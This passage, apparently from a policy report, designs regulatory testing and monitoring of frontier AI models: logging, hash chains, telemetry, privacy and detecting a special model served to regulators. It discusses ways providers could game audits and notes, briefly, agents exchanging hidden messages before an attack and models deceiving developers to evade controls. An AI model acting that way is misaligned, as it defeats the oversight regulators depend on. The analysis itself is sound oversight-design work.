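| Guaranteed throughput | 1.25 million tokens a minute | Leaves half as much again for repeated runs |
| Simultaneous runs | 400 | Runs lasting an hour require 250 at once |
| Latency | No worse than for the best-served paying customers | Slow replies make every run longer |
| Availability | 99.5 per cent, with lost time added to the deadline | Allows 36 minutes of downtime in five days |
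| Burst allowance | Double throughput for 15 minutes, with no limit on how quickly traffic grows | Many runs may start together |
| Notice of outages | Five working days if planned, 15 minutes if not | Lets the evaluator reschedule runs and discard broken ones |

Latency matters even when throughput is high, because an agent must finish one step before it starts the next. If slow replies stretched each run from one hour to two, the evaluator would need 500 simultaneous runs to finish on time. The standard should also require the server to report errors clearly. If a server failure stops an agent halfway through a test, counting that run as a pass would make the model look safer than it is.

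These guarantees are commercially realistic, since OpenAI already sells businesses predictable capacity through its Reserved Tier. If the regulator's connection fails for more than a few hours, the provider could let the regulator run product tests through the customer channel. For tests that need filters turned off or access to model internals, it could offer supervised access on its premises.

### Who should pay

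The EU regulation doesn't specify who pays for the computing. If regulators paid list prices, they would have to ration tests. The American testing centre's $10 million annual budget would cover about eight tests, each with 300,000 agent runs and costing roughly $1.2 million, with nothing left for staff. List prices also include the provider's profit, and a version without safeguards may have no list price, so the provider could set its own.

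It would be better for large providers to give the regulator a fixed amount of free computing as a condition of selling their models. The bill for a 30,000-run test is small for a company with billions in revenue. Beyond that quota, the regulator could pay the provider's audited cost, which would still give the regulator a reason to choose an efficient test. A developer with little revenue would need a smaller quota or public support.

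The company being evaluated should not pay evaluators' salaries and fees directly. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. The regulator could collect a levy from all large providers and distribute it to evaluators, so the industry would still bear most of the cost. Free computing from the company creates less of a conflict of interest, provided the company can't reduce the quota after a bad result.

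## Who keeps the record of the regulator's queries

If a regulator fines a company over a dangerous reply from its model, the company's lawyers will want proof that the model produced it. The regulator therefore needs a complete record of every test, including the requests, settings, replies and times. The provider also has reason to keep logs, which help it notice misuse and theft, since an account that can turn off a model's filters is a likely target for thieves. But a provider that can read the regulator's queries can train on them, or fix only the failures the regulator is testing for.

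A company may need to change very few answers to pass an audit. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) considers an audit that checks whether a model approves two groups of people equally often, with 200 queries about each group. Changing one answer moves a group's approval rate by half a percentage point, so a company one point over the permitted gap needs to change only two of its 400 answers.

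### The searches Meta cleaned up

In 2018 Meta opened the Ad Library, a public database of its advertisements that anyone can search by keyword. In 2024 Japanese regulators were using it to look for scams, including fraudulent investment schemes and fake celebrity endorsements made with AI. Reuters' *Meta created ‘playbook’ to fend off pressure to crack down on scammers* (2026), which draws on internal company documents, reports that Meta feared Japan would make it verify every advertiser's identity. Meta estimated that doing this worldwide would cost about $2 billion, plus up to 4.8 per cent of its revenue.

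Meta's staff realised that the regulators were using the library as a "simple test" of the company's work against scams. They identified the keywords and celebrity names that Japanese users of the library searched most often to find scam ads. They then ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted fraudulent-looking ads from both the library and Meta's platforms. They wrote that they wanted to make such content "not findable" for "regulators, investigators and journalists". By the end they were finding fewer than 100 scam ads a week, and none in the last four days. A ruling-party member of parliament said publicly that fraudulent ads were decreasing, and Japan did not require verification.

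Meta then used the method in other countries. Its staff built keyword lists for each country, "meant to mimic what regulators may search for". They also changed the library to show only active ads by default, which hid past scams, and to recheck the ads that each search returned.

Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, told Reuters that removing scam ads from the library was not misleading. The company also removed them from its platforms, he said, so fewer scams in the library meant fewer scams overall. He added that user reports of scams had fallen by 50 per cent in a year, and disputed that Meta had tried to stall or weaken regulation.

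Deleting only the scam ads that regulators are likely to find makes their searches useless as a measurement, although Stone is right that deleting a scam ad protects the people who would have seen it. Suppose a platform carries 20,000 scam ads and the regulator's keywords find 400 of them. If the company deletes those 400, the regulator finds none, but 98 per cent of the scams are still running. An earlier story in the series, reprinted in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*, cites a December 2024 Meta document estimating that the company's platforms were showing users 15 billion "higher risk" scam ads a day worldwide.

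Godinot and colleagues write that Meta monitored the search terms the regulators themselves used, but Reuters reports that Meta tracked popular searches by Japanese users in general and used them as a guide to what regulators would see. A provider with logs from an evaluation interface wouldn't have to guess what regulators were looking at, because every query would come from the regulator.

### Switching off the provider's logs

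The EU regulation lets the Commission disable logging, but only as far as an evaluation requires. The Meta case makes this power easier to understand. The Commission could probably justify switching off the logs for a secret set of questions about pathogens, but probably not for a test with published prompts. The regulation doesn't specify who should keep a record in the provider's place.

Companies object that without logs they could not detect an intruder. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) lists stolen credentials and access that outlasts its purpose among seven security risks of outside testing. The report, which Google supported, covers private evaluators and not regulators, but regulators' credentials can also be stolen. A thief could then question an unfiltered model about weapons, and the provider would have no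 record to investigate afterwards.

The need to detect stolen accounts is a good reason to keep some logs, but a weaker one for letting the provider read the queries. A security team can often spot a stolen account from where it connects, when, and how much text it requests. The team would need to read the text only occasionally, for instance to find out what a thief had obtained.

### Dividing the record

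The regulator and the provider could therefore keep different parts of the record:

| Record | Regulator | Provider |
|---|---|---|
| Full requests and replies | Readable copy | Encrypted copy that it can't open alone |
| Account, network address and connection times | Readable copy | Readable copy |
| Volume of text | Exact count for each request | Hourly totals |
| Security alerts | Type, time and the text that caused them | Type and time only |
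| Signed fingerprints of the log | Copy | Copy |

The provider gets only hourly totals because exact counts could reveal the type of test. For example, 200 short requests, then a fine-tuning job, then the same 200 requests again would suggest that the regulator was looking for a hidden ability.

The provider's server could make the encrypted copy with public-key encryption, in which one key locks the data and a different one unlocks it. The server would hold only the locking key. A method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979 can split the unlocking key into three shares, any two of which can rebuild it. The regulator, the provider and an independent official, such as a judge, could each hold a share. The provider could then open the log with the official's agreement even if the regulator objected, but neither the provider nor the regulator could open it alone. Using a new key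 each day would limit how much text each opening revealed.

The law should list the grounds for opening the log, such as evidence of a stolen password or a dispute about what a reply contained. It should also set a short deadline for the official's decision, because a company investigating a theft can't wait weeks.

Encryption protects the stored log, but an ordinary server still has to read each query to answer it, and a dishonest provider could copy the text at that point. A trusted execution environment can prevent this, and cryptographic methods can hide which queries matter to an audit. Without these protections, the regulator relies on a legal ban that may be hard to enforce.

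### How a hash chain exposes a changed entry

The signed fingerprints let each side prove what the log contained without giving the other a readable copy. They rely on a hash function, which turns any amount of data into a short code. The same data always gives the same code, and changing even one character gives a completely different one. With a good hash function, nobody can feasibly find a second text that has the same code.

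A hash chain links the entries of a log by including each entry's code in the calculation of the next. Suppose the evaluator asks North, the fictional provider from earlier examples, three dangerous questions. North's model refuses two and answers the other. (These codes are invented, and real ones are much longer.)

| Entry | Original text | Data used to calculate the code | Original code | Code after someone changes entry 2 |
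|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Question 41: refused | Entry 1 | 4f2a | 4f2a |
| 2 | Question 42: gave instructions | Code of entry 1, plus entry 2 | 91c7 | 2d80 |
| 3 | Question 43: refused | Code of entry 2, plus entry 3 | e05b | b316 |

After the third question, the regulator and North both sign the last code, e05b, and each keeps a copy. A year later, North produces a log in which the model refused question 42 as well. An expert recalculates the codes from North's log and gets b316 as the last code, which doesn't match the one North signed. If both sides also kept the intermediate codes, the expert can see that the logs first differ at entry 2.

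North could recalculate every code after the altered entry to make its log look consistent, but it couldn't change the signed copy of e05b that the regulator holds. The same check would expose a regulator that made a refusal look like a dangerous answer.

Even if North stores only the codes, it might work out a short question by hashing likely candidates until one matches. Adding a long random number to each entry before hashing prevents this.

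A hash chain can't detect a query that nobody recorded. It also can't show that an entry was true, so if North's server wrongly recorded that its filters were off, the chain would preserve the mistake. Entries made since the last signed code could also disappear without causing a mismatch.

Signing a new code every minute would limit that last problem. To catch missing queries, the server could number each request and count all the tokens it processes for the regulator. If the count is 6.3 billion and the transcripts contain 6 billion, someone has to explain the missing 300 million. These checks would also protect the company, since a regulator might otherwise keep only the runs that went badly. They wouldn't reveal tests that the regulator ran through an ordinary customer account.

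### The audit trail for American securities

American securities regulators already run a shared record on a much larger scale. They once sent brokers paper questionnaires, called blue sheets for their colour, and later combined data from separate electronic systems. The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail* (2026) describes that process as slow and error-prone. In 2012 the SEC ordered the exchanges and the brokers' regulatory body to build a single system, the Consolidated Audit Trail, which they finished in 2024.

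The trail follows each order for a share or option from the moment a broker receives it until someone executes or cancels it. When a broker sends an order to an exchange, the broker reports sending it, the exchange reports receiving it, and the system links the two reports. An evaluation interface could similarly link the logs of the regulator's software and the provider's server. This would expose any request that appeared in only one log, which a hash chain alone can't ensure.

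Some trading firms want to end this duplicate reporting to save money. In its 2016 plan, the SEC expected the system to take in about 14.6 trillion records a year, but it took in 154 trillion events in 2024. The SEC also expected the system to cost about $55.8 million a year to run, but the first budget for 2025 was more than $248 million.

Text records of AI tests would be tiny by comparison. A test with 30,000 agent runs of fifty steps each would create 1.5 million entries, and its 6 billion tokens would take up roughly 24 gigabytes as text, which fits on a cheap memory stick. Storing the raw activations from the same test would take 12 million gigabytes, at the earlier figure of 2 gigabytes per 1,000 tokens. The log should therefore normally hold the regulator's program and its results, which someone can reproduce by rerunning the program on a stored copy of the model.

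Some of the longest disputes over the trail have been about personal data. The original plan was to collect investors' names, addresses, dates of birth and social security numbers. The SEC dropped the most sensitive items in 2020 and American investors' names and addresses in 2025. In January 2026 it let the exchanges delete the customer details they already held. Regulators still use the older request system to get information the trail no longer contains. This is less convenient for investigators, but it shows that a detailed shared record can work without storing every sensitive item in one place.

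A regulator can also lose sensitive data itself. Randall (2026), in *Sensitive-data lapse at SEC intensifies calls*, reports that the American Securities Association, a trade group, cited an investigation into leaked SEC case files as proof that personal data in the trail remains at risk. An AI regulator's transcripts might contain working instructions for an attack, so leaking them could do more harm than leaking investors' names.

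The SEC has cut the cost of the Consolidated Audit Trail by relaxing deadlines for linking records, limiting some search functions and allowing cheaper storage for older data. Its 2026 budget is about $156 million. XBRL International's *SEC pushes ahead with cost reductions to Consolidated Audit Trail* (2026) reports that further changes in March, including shorter data retention, should save $50 million to $70 million a year compared with the 2025 budget. The expense of running a log can therefore lead to the loss of some records it was built to keep.

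In July 2025 an appeals court threw out the SEC's method of dividing the bill for the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) between exchanges and brokers, and the exchanges kept the system running on reserves. In *It's Time for the SEC to Take Direct Control of the CAT*, SIFMA, a trade body for brokers and other financial firms, blames flaws in funding and governance for "significant cost overruns". In November 2026 the SEC proposed taking over the system and paying for it with money from Congress. Comments are due by 25 January 2027, according to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026).

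The proposal would also require firms to keep most of their clocks within 50 milliseconds of federal time standards and check them throughout the trading day. An evaluation interface could tolerate a larger error, because it could match most entries by request number. But both sides would still need synchronized clocks to connect a reply with a software update or a security alert.

### How long to keep the records

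The EU regulation doesn't set a retention period for evaluation logs, but it gives the Commission five years to impose a fine, counted from the conduct or, if the conduct continued, from the day it stopped. Certain steps, including a request for access to evaluate a model, restart the five years. The Commission can't fine a company after ten years in total, not counting time when the Commission's decision is before the EU's Court of Justice.

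Ten years is therefore a sensible minimum for transcripts that might support a fine, with an extension if a case is in court. Both sides should keep the signed codes for as long as the transcripts. A provider needs its connection records mainly to investigate intrusions, so two years might be enough for those. The regulator could move dangerous transcripts to encrypted offline storage once the evaluation ends, and destroy the keys when the retention period expires.

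The provider would also have to keep its fixed copy of the tested model for the same ten years. At two bytes per weight, a model with a trillion weights takes up about 2 terabytes. Storing that much data is cheap, but maintaining hardware and software that can still run the model after ten years will be harder.

### What the accused company may see

Before it fines a company, the Commission must send preliminary findings and let the company respond. Article 8 of the regulation then entitles the company to every document that the findings mention, with business secrets and other confidential information removed. A limited number of outside lawyers, economists and technical experts hired by the company may normally see all the documents in the file without redactions. They may not share what they read with anyone who hasn't signed the terms of disclosure, and the Commission can require them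 to read some documents on its premises.

The company has no right to see the Commission's internal documents. Test transcripts would probably be part of the file if the Commission relied on them, but the Commission might argue that its plans for future tests are internal. It might also try to redact secret prompts from the company's copy as confidential information. The regulation doesn't specifically mention test questions, so a court may have to decide both points.

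Article 8 is a reasonable compromise, because a company can't properly answer an accusation based on a prompt that nobody on its side has seen. But it makes the defence harder. The engineers who know the model best may see only redacted transcripts, while the outside experts who see everything may never have worked with it. These experts have one week to ask the Commission to share more documents with the company, and the Commission will agree only in exceptional cases. The company may get as little as 21 days to respond to the findings, and a single test with 30,000 agent runs could take five of those days, although the company can ask for more time.

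The Commission could protect its tests by basing its findings on a few prompts and keeping equivalent ones in reserve. The file should still include the results of every run, because an expert who sees one dangerous reply will want to know whether it came from ten attempts or 30,000.

### Testing a disputed result again

The signed log can show whether a transcript is genuine, but the company may accept the transcript and argue that the reply was a fluke. Then someone has to run the test again. The experts can't send the secret prompts to the company's ordinary servers, because that would reveal prompts they have promised not to disclose. They would need a trusted execution environment or a machine the company can't monitor.

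The new test should use the fixed copy of the model, not the current product. The experts can use the logged seed to try to reproduce a particular reply. Replaying logged answers can also help check which weights produced them. A replay that gives a different answer doesn't prove the log is false, because small differences in how chips do arithmetic can change a reply.

To check a failure rate, the experts need enough new runs to tell a real difference from chance. Suppose the Commission found 30 harmful replies in 500 attempts (6 per cent), and the experts find 18 in 500 (3.6 per cent). The company might say that the Commission greatly exaggerated the problem. But even if the true rate hadn't changed, two independent tests of this size would differ by at least that much about one time in thirteen. Before the new test begins, both sides should therefore agree on the number of runs and on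 what result would overturn the finding.

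## Automatic reporting from models in use

A regulator's tests show how a model answers the questions an evaluator chose to ask, but not how many members of the public ask such questions or what the model's agents do on customers' computers. A model that gives useful help with 2 per cent of dangerous requests in tests would help about once a day if the public sent 50 such requests a day, and about 1,000 times a day if the public sent 50,000. Only records of real use can show how many requests the public sends.

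Telemetry means measurements that a system in use automatically sends to whoever monitors it. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the field for the American testing centre, using three workshops and 87 papers. It found wide agreement that somebody should monitor AI systems after release, but methods and vocabulary were still immature. Telemetry can't replace tests, because it covers only what users have already tried and would miss a dangerous ability that nobody has found.

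### Sending and fetching

A provider can send data to the regulator or keep it in a store for the regulator to fetch. Sending suits urgent news, such as the theft of a model's weights, because the regulator doesn't have to ask. Fetching suits bulky records, and it lets the regulator go back to the details when a total looks odd. But a provider that can see which records the regulator opens may work out what the regulator is investigating, much as Meta used popular searches to guess what Japanese officials would see. Copying the whole store every day would avoid revealing which records interest the regulator.

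### What a frontier model could report

Some measurements would mean nearly the same thing at every company, while others depend on how each company builds its filters.

| Measurement | What the provider would report | Comparable between companies? |
|---|---|---|
| Version changes | Time, new fingerprint and share of traffic affected | Yes, if every fingerprint covers the same components |
| Compute spent on internal use | Operations per month | Nearly, once a rule defines internal use |
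| Agent actions outside permission | Attempts and completed actions per million | Only where software can check the permission |
| Safeguard triggers | Filter activations per million requests | No |
| Refusal rates | Share of requests the model declines | No |
| Blocked misuse | Suspended accounts, by type of misuse | No |

Version changes are the easiest to report and perhaps the most useful, because the regulator then knows when to repeat a test. Brundage and colleagues want this kind of automated monitoring for API behaviour and what they call configuration drift. The provider should also report the share of traffic each configuration receives, since companies often try several on different users at once.

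Internal compute matters because a company could run thousands of copies of an unreleased model on its own research without any outside customers. Ansari (2026) points out in *Beyond Training* that the compute thresholds in European and American rules cover training but not use. The amount of compute is simple to calculate. For example, 10,000 chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, running at 40 per cent of that speed for 30 days, perform about 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's training threshold. Classifying the work is harder. When a model writes training data for its successor, for instance, one company might count the computing as internal use and another as training.

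Software can check each action an agent takes against a list of permitted actions. *KNOX* (Duddu, Caulfield and He, 2026) describes a testing system that runs agents in a trusted execution environment. It records every action, and a verdict on whether the action broke the rules, in a form that several regulators can check. A provider could adapt this for agents in use. But many permissions are vague. If a user tells an agent to "tidy up" a folder and it deletes old photographs, two companies might reasonably disagree about whether it exceeded its instructions. A common standard could count only breaches of explicit rules, though it would miss some serious cases. For example, OpenAI's agents found a way to exchange messages before they attacked Hugging Face, and such a count would have missed those messages if no rule covered the channel they used.

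Filter counts can be misleading even when they are accurate. Suppose two providers, North and South, each receive 10 million requests a day, of which 2,000 are dangerous. North's filter blocks 1,800 dangerous requests and 8,200 harmless ones. South's blocks 1,000 dangerous requests and 1,000 harmless ones. North reports 10,000 triggers and South only 2,000, yet South lets through five times as many dangerous requests. Refusal rates have the same problem. A rise in suspended accounts is also ambiguous, since it could mean more misuse or better detection.

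The regulator could get comparable figures by having both companies run the same classifier on a random sample of requests. The sample must be large because dangerous requests are rare. Among 100,000 requests there would be about 20 dangerous ones, and chance alone could easily produce anything from 12 to 29. Among a million there would be about 200, and the usual range would be roughly 172 to 228, which is proportionally much narrower. Each company's own counts would still be worth collecting for trends, since a filter that suddenly triggers half as often after an update may have stopped working.

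### Monitors on power-plant chimneys

American power plants have reported their pollution automatically since the 1990s, when the Acid Rain Program began requiring them to hold an allowance for every ton of sulphur dioxide they emit. Plants can trade these allowances, which gives them a financial reason to underreport their emissions. EPA's *Part 75 Emissions Monitoring Technical Questions and Answers* (2025) explains that allowances keep a consistent value only if every plant measures its emissions accurately.

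Most plants have instruments in the chimney that measure sulphur dioxide concentration and gas flow, which together give the mass emitted. The instruments take a reading at least every 15 minutes, software averages the readings by hour, and the plant files the results electronically every quarter. Because the monitor runs whenever the plant does, there is no separate test to detect, whereas software in Volkswagen's cars could detect emissions tests.

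The plant must also test the instrument. Every day it feeds in gas of a known concentration and compares the reading with that value. Every quarter it repeats the check at three concentrations, and once or twice a year testers measure the chimney gas with separate equipment. If the plant's monitor reads consistently low, the plant must multiply later readings by a correction factor, but it may not adjust them downward if the monitor reads high. The Code of Federal Regulations (2021) calls a monitor that fails these checks "out-of-control", and the plant must treat its readings as missing.

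A plant could benefit from missing readings during a week of high emissions. eCFR's *Missing Data Substitution Procedures* (2026), the current text of the rules, therefore requires the plant to fill each gap with a number that is less favorable to it the less reliable its past monitoring has been. The table shows what a hypothetical plant would report for a 30-hour gap if it measured 200 parts per million just before and after.

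| Share of the last 8,760 operating hours with valid data | Value for each missing hour | Parts per million |
|---|---|---|
| 95 per cent or more | Level that 90 per cent of the last 720 valid hours did not exceed | 260 |
| 90 to 95 per cent | Level that 95 per cent of them did not exceed | 300 |
| 80 to 90 per cent | Highest of the last 720 valid hours | 400 |
| Below 80 per cent | Highest concentration the plant could potentially emit | 1,200 |

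At the bottom of the scale, the plant needs six times as many allowances for a missing hour as for a normal one. The regulator doesn't have to prove why the monitor stopped.

A plant in the top band can fill a gap of up to 24 hours in its data with the average of the hours on either side, so it could switch off the monitor while its sulphur scrubber was broken and report a normal day. A separate rule largely prevents this by requiring the plant to report the maximum potential value unless it documents that the scrubber was working. According to EPA's *Monitoring Insights* (2021), the substitute values most likely to overstate emissions make up 0.2 per cent or less of the sulphur dioxide and carbon dioxide data. That share could be low because gaps are expensive for plants or because the instruments are reliable.

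An AI regulator could test a provider's telemetry with a known number of breaches, much as calibration gas of known concentration is used to test an emissions monitor. It could open ordinary customer accounts, run agents that deliberately commit 100 breaches of explicit rules, and check how many the telemetry counts. If the telemetry counts 80, the provider would have to multiply its reported total by 1.25 until it fixed the telemetry. The provider must not be able to recognise the accounts, or it could count those breaches with special care.

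The rule for missing data is harder to apply to AI companies, because they don't buy allowances for unauthorised actions. An unfavourable substitute value would cost them nothing unless the law attached a consequence, such as making the company pay for an evaluation whenever the value passed a limit.

### Denmark's sealed gambling records

Online casinos, like AI providers, produce their records in software, so a regulator can't monitor them with a physical sensor, as it can monitor emissions from a chimney. Denmark's *Executive Order on online casinos*, in force since July 2025, requires each operator to keep its game data in a store called SAFE, on a server physically separate from the gambling system. The Danish regulator has online access to the store and can copy the data it needs.

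The Danish Gambling Authority specifies the format of every record. Operators must send a record of each bet to the store within five minutes, but they report casino games only once a player's session ends. They must also file each day's totals by four o'clock the next morning, so the regulator can compare them with the individual records. Operators must check that their files fit the format before saving them, and the authority supplies a free program for this. The store must hold the last 12 months of data, and the operator archives a further 48 months.

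A system called Tamper Token seals the records. The Ministry of Taxation's *Instructions for technical requirements* (2012) sets out the original procedure:

1. The operator requests a token from the regulator and receives an identification number and a starting key.
2. It uses the key to calculate a code from the first file of records.
3. That code becomes the key for the second file, and so on through the day.
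4. When the token expires, normally after 24 hours, the operator sends the last code to the regulator.
5. The regulator can later download the files, repeat the calculation and see whether the codes match.

This is a hash chain with a secret starting point. The operator can alter a record and recalculate the rest of the chain until it sends the last code, which gives it up to a day. The authority can shorten this interval. A shorter interval wouldn't stop an operator from writing a false record in the first place, but an accredited company must certify the gambling system before use, and players can see at least 90 days of their own bets and complain about errors.

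Model telemetry would need similar outside checks. Ansari judged that commercial technology already exists to support 15 of 20 methods for governing models in use, but assumed that the company would cooperate.

Denmark's handling of change is also worth copying. An operator that finds an error must send corrected files under a new token and may not delete the faulty ones. When the format changed in 2012, every operator had to switch at the same moment, and one daily report covered 26 hours to make the dates line up. Before offering a new type of game, an operator must agree with the authority on what records to keep for it. AI providers could likewise be required to agree with the regulator on what a new kind of agent will record before launching it. This might delay the product slightly, but it would keep the regulator from going months without data.

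Each Danish record links a bet to a player through an identifier that the operator assigns. The regulator can therefore follow one person's gambling without seeing a name, which raises the question of how anonymous such data is.

### Los Angeles and the shared scooters

Rental scooters spread across Los Angeles in 2017, parked wherever the last rider had stopped. From 2018 the city's transport department made each company supply data through an API called the Mobility Data Specification. Companies had to report in real time where and when each trip began and ended, and report the route within 24 hours. The data contained no names.

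Uber, which rented scooters under the name Jump, refused to supply the real-time data on privacy grounds. Los Angeles suspended its permit (Los Angeles Times, *L.A. suspends Uber's permit to rent out electric scooters and bikes*, 2019), and a hearing officer upheld the suspension. According to Smart Cities Dive, he found that Uber had no evidence of anyone using the data to identify riders, though he also saw flaws in the city's case. Uber sued, then dropped the suit in 2020 after Lime took over its scooters.

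Justin Sanchez, a rider, also sued, with lawyers from the American Civil Liberties Union. He argued that the city could combine the trip records with other data to work out who had visited a clinic or a friend. The trial judge dismissed the case, writing that the city's collection of data "may be more appropriately addressed as a matter of public policy" (Bicycle Retailer, 2021). On appeal, seven technology and planning experts supported Sanchez in a brief arguing that the lower court was wrong to treat the data as anonymous (Albert, 2021, *Clinic Files Technologists' Brief in Ninth Circuit Scooter Privacy Case*).

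The appeals court agreed with her. In *Justin Sanchez v. Ladot*, Judge Hurwitz (2022) relied on the third-party doctrine, an American rule that people can't reasonably expect privacy in information they voluntarily give to a company. Sanchez knew the company tracked his rides, because that was how it charged him. Each record also tracked a scooter for only one trip, whereas the phone records in an earlier Supreme Court case tracked one man for 127 days. Collecting the data was not a search, even though the city might later work out who was riding. California's electronic privacy law gave Sanchez no right to bring this kind of suit.

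The city won completely, but the court later amended its opinion to stress how narrow it was, according to MLex's *US appeals court emphasizes narrowness of opinion in rejecting privacy claims*. Counts of filter triggers or version changes should easily pass the same test, but conversations probably wouldn't, because someone may talk to one chatbot for years about illness, work and marriage, which is closer to the phone records than to a scooter ride. Another American appeals court held in 2010 that the government needs a warrant to read stored emails. European law is stricter about records without any content. In 2014 the EU's Court of Justice struck down a directive that made telecoms companies keep data on everyone's calls and locations, even though the data didn't include what people said.

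### What providers report now

The laws in force mostly require reports of particular events. Under the EU's AI Act, providers of models with systemic risk must report serious incidents, and the Code of Practice sets deadlines of two to 15 days for a first report, depending on the harm. Since January 2026, California has required frontier developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. Large developers there must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months.

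The FRONTIER Act would create a federal requirement for developers to report incidents, including theft of weights and loss of control, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan. Developers would also have to report a model that deceives them to get around controls, if this happens outside a designed test and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A company can report an incident only after noticing it and deciding that it qualifies. Regular measurements could let the regulator notice an incident before the company does.

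Companies publish some figures voluntarily. Anthropic has published counts of banned accounts, and both Anthropic and OpenAI describe selected cases of misuse. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that would be 1.2 million people. OpenAI warned that because such conversations are rare, small differences in method can change the figure considerably. A rival's lower figure might therefore reflect only a stricter definition.

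*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores AI companies on what they disclose, with seven indicators for monitoring after release and others for how people use the models. The average overall score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40, and use and impact were among the subjects companies disclosed least about.

### Summaries without conversations

Providers can already study millions of conversations without showing them to a person. Anthropic described one such system, Clio, in December 2024. A model first writes a short description of each conversation, leaving out personal details. Software then groups similar descriptions and discards groups with too few users. A model gives each remaining group a title, such as "help with tax forms", and analysts see the titles and the size of each group. In a test on about 20,000 artificial conversations with known topics, Clio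 recovered the mix of topics with 94 per cent accuracy.

OpenAI's researchers used automatic classifiers in a similar way for a 2025 study of how people use ChatGPT, without anyone reading the messages. A regulator could write its own categories, such as "asks how to grow a listed pathogen", and have each provider return the totals. The regulator would still have to trust the provider to run the classifier on all the conversations rather than a favorable selection, unless the classifier ran in a trusted execution environment with a count of everything that entered it.

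### What privacy protections cost

*International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) warns that overly broad monitoring could become surveillance of legitimate users. The danger is greater when the data goes to a government, and honest users might stop asking chatbots about an illness or a protest. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) notes, however, that login attempts and session patterns can reveal unauthorised access without exposing sensitive content. It also observes that AI companies have a commercial incentive to compete by monitoring less, which a common legal requirement would reduce.

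For most purposes the regulator needs only totals, but even totals can reveal information about individuals. If a provider reports 101 users in a category one day and 100 the next, and the regulator knows which customer closed an account in between, it has learned what that customer was asking about. Differential privacy, one of the methods *Asymmetry by Design* mentions, hides individuals by adding a random number to each total. With a commonly used distribution for that number and a fairly strict privacy setting, the error stays within 30 about 95 per cent of the time. An error of that size hardly matters for a total of 50,000 users but makes a total of four meaningless. The provider must also limit how often it answers the same question, because the regulator could otherwise average the answers to remove the noise.

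A minimum group size is simpler. If the provider reports only categories with at least 100 users, nobody can easily pick out one person, but five people planning an attack with a pathogen will never appear in the reports. For the most serious categories, the provider could report only that the number of users is above zero. The regulator could then ask for an evaluation of the relevant safeguards without learning who the users were.

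Reading a particular person's conversations should require a warrant. ZwillGen's *Administrative Requirement for E-Scooter Location Records Not a Fourth Amendment Search* (2022) notes that, even for location data, the scooter ruling left open whether police need a warrant for one customer's history. Warrants take time and a judge will want grounds for suspicion, so they can't be used to discover a danger that nobody suspects. They are also useless if the provider has already deleted the conversation, but a preservation order could make the provider keep specified records while the judge decides, without giving the regulator a copy.

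## Detecting a special model served to the regulator

### Volkswagen's test software

In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of fitting about 482,000 diesel cars with software that recognised an official emissions test. The software monitored steering, speed, air pressure and how long the engine had been running. In a laboratory test the wheels turn on rollers while the steering wheel stays still, which rarely happens on a road. The car used its full pollution controls when the readings matched a test, but on the road it emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen later said about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

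Volkswagen's diesel cars would have passed the laboratory test however often regulators repeated it. In 2013, engineers at West Virginia University used portable instruments to test three diesel cars on ordinary roads for the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research nonprofit. Two Volkswagens emitted between 5 and 35 times the limit. A BMW mostly met it, so road conditions alone couldn't explain the Volkswagens' emissions, but the measurements didn't reveal the cause. Volkswagen blamed technical faults and unusual driving conditions for more than a year. It admitted cheating on the test only after regulators threatened not to approve its 2016 models.

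Since September 2017 the EU has required new car models to pass a road test as well as a laboratory one. It had begun drafting the rules before the scandal. At first they let cars emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides on the road, partly because traffic, weather and portable instruments vary.

Testing an AI model through the regulator's connection is like testing a car in the laboratory, and testing it through an ordinary customer's account is like testing the car on the road. The regulator needs to do both and allow for some differences in the results that don't come from deception.

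### What a provider could change

A provider might want its model to look safer than it is, or less capable of dangerous tasks. The provider could change any part of the system that produces a reply, but most of these changes can also happen for innocent reasons.

| Part of the system | Possible change for the regulator | Innocent reason for a difference |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | A more cautious or less capable version | An update reached one connection first |
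| System prompt | Extra instructions to refuse | The finished product has its own instructions |
| Safeguards | Stricter filters | The evaluator asked for different settings |
| Routing | Risky requests go to a weaker model | The usual servers were busy |
| Compute per answer | Less reasoning, and so lower scores on dangerous skills | Customers on different plans get different limits |

Two honest tests can also give different results because they were run at different times. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) had language models decide whether to invest in start-ups whose founders differed only in gender, origin and university. Only one of the four models tested in September 2025 was still available a year later under the same name and through the same route. It still favoured founders from elite universities, but the advantage had shrunk by about a fifth. The providers promised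 between zero and six months' notice before retiring or changing models, and they missed their own deadlines in both cases that Facchini could check.

A difference between two sets of replies is therefore poor evidence of deceit unless the provider has said that the systems were the same, which it would do in the signed record attached to each reply. If the records from both connections show the same fingerprint and settings but the replies clearly differ, the provider has to explain the discrepancy.

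### Buying the model like anyone else

The simplest check is to buy ordinary access under another name and send the same prompts through it and the official connection. EU law already lets product inspectors buy samples under a cover identity. An AI regulator would need many accounts with different payment details and network addresses, because the developer could easily spot a single account that copied every query from the official connection. The regulator should also send the two sets of prompts at similar times and in different random orders, so that a model update isn't mistaken for a special model.

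The evaluator must set the official connection to use the same filters, system prompt and reasoning limits as the public product before comparing the two. The comparison can't check a helpful-only version or an unreleased model, because customers can't buy either.

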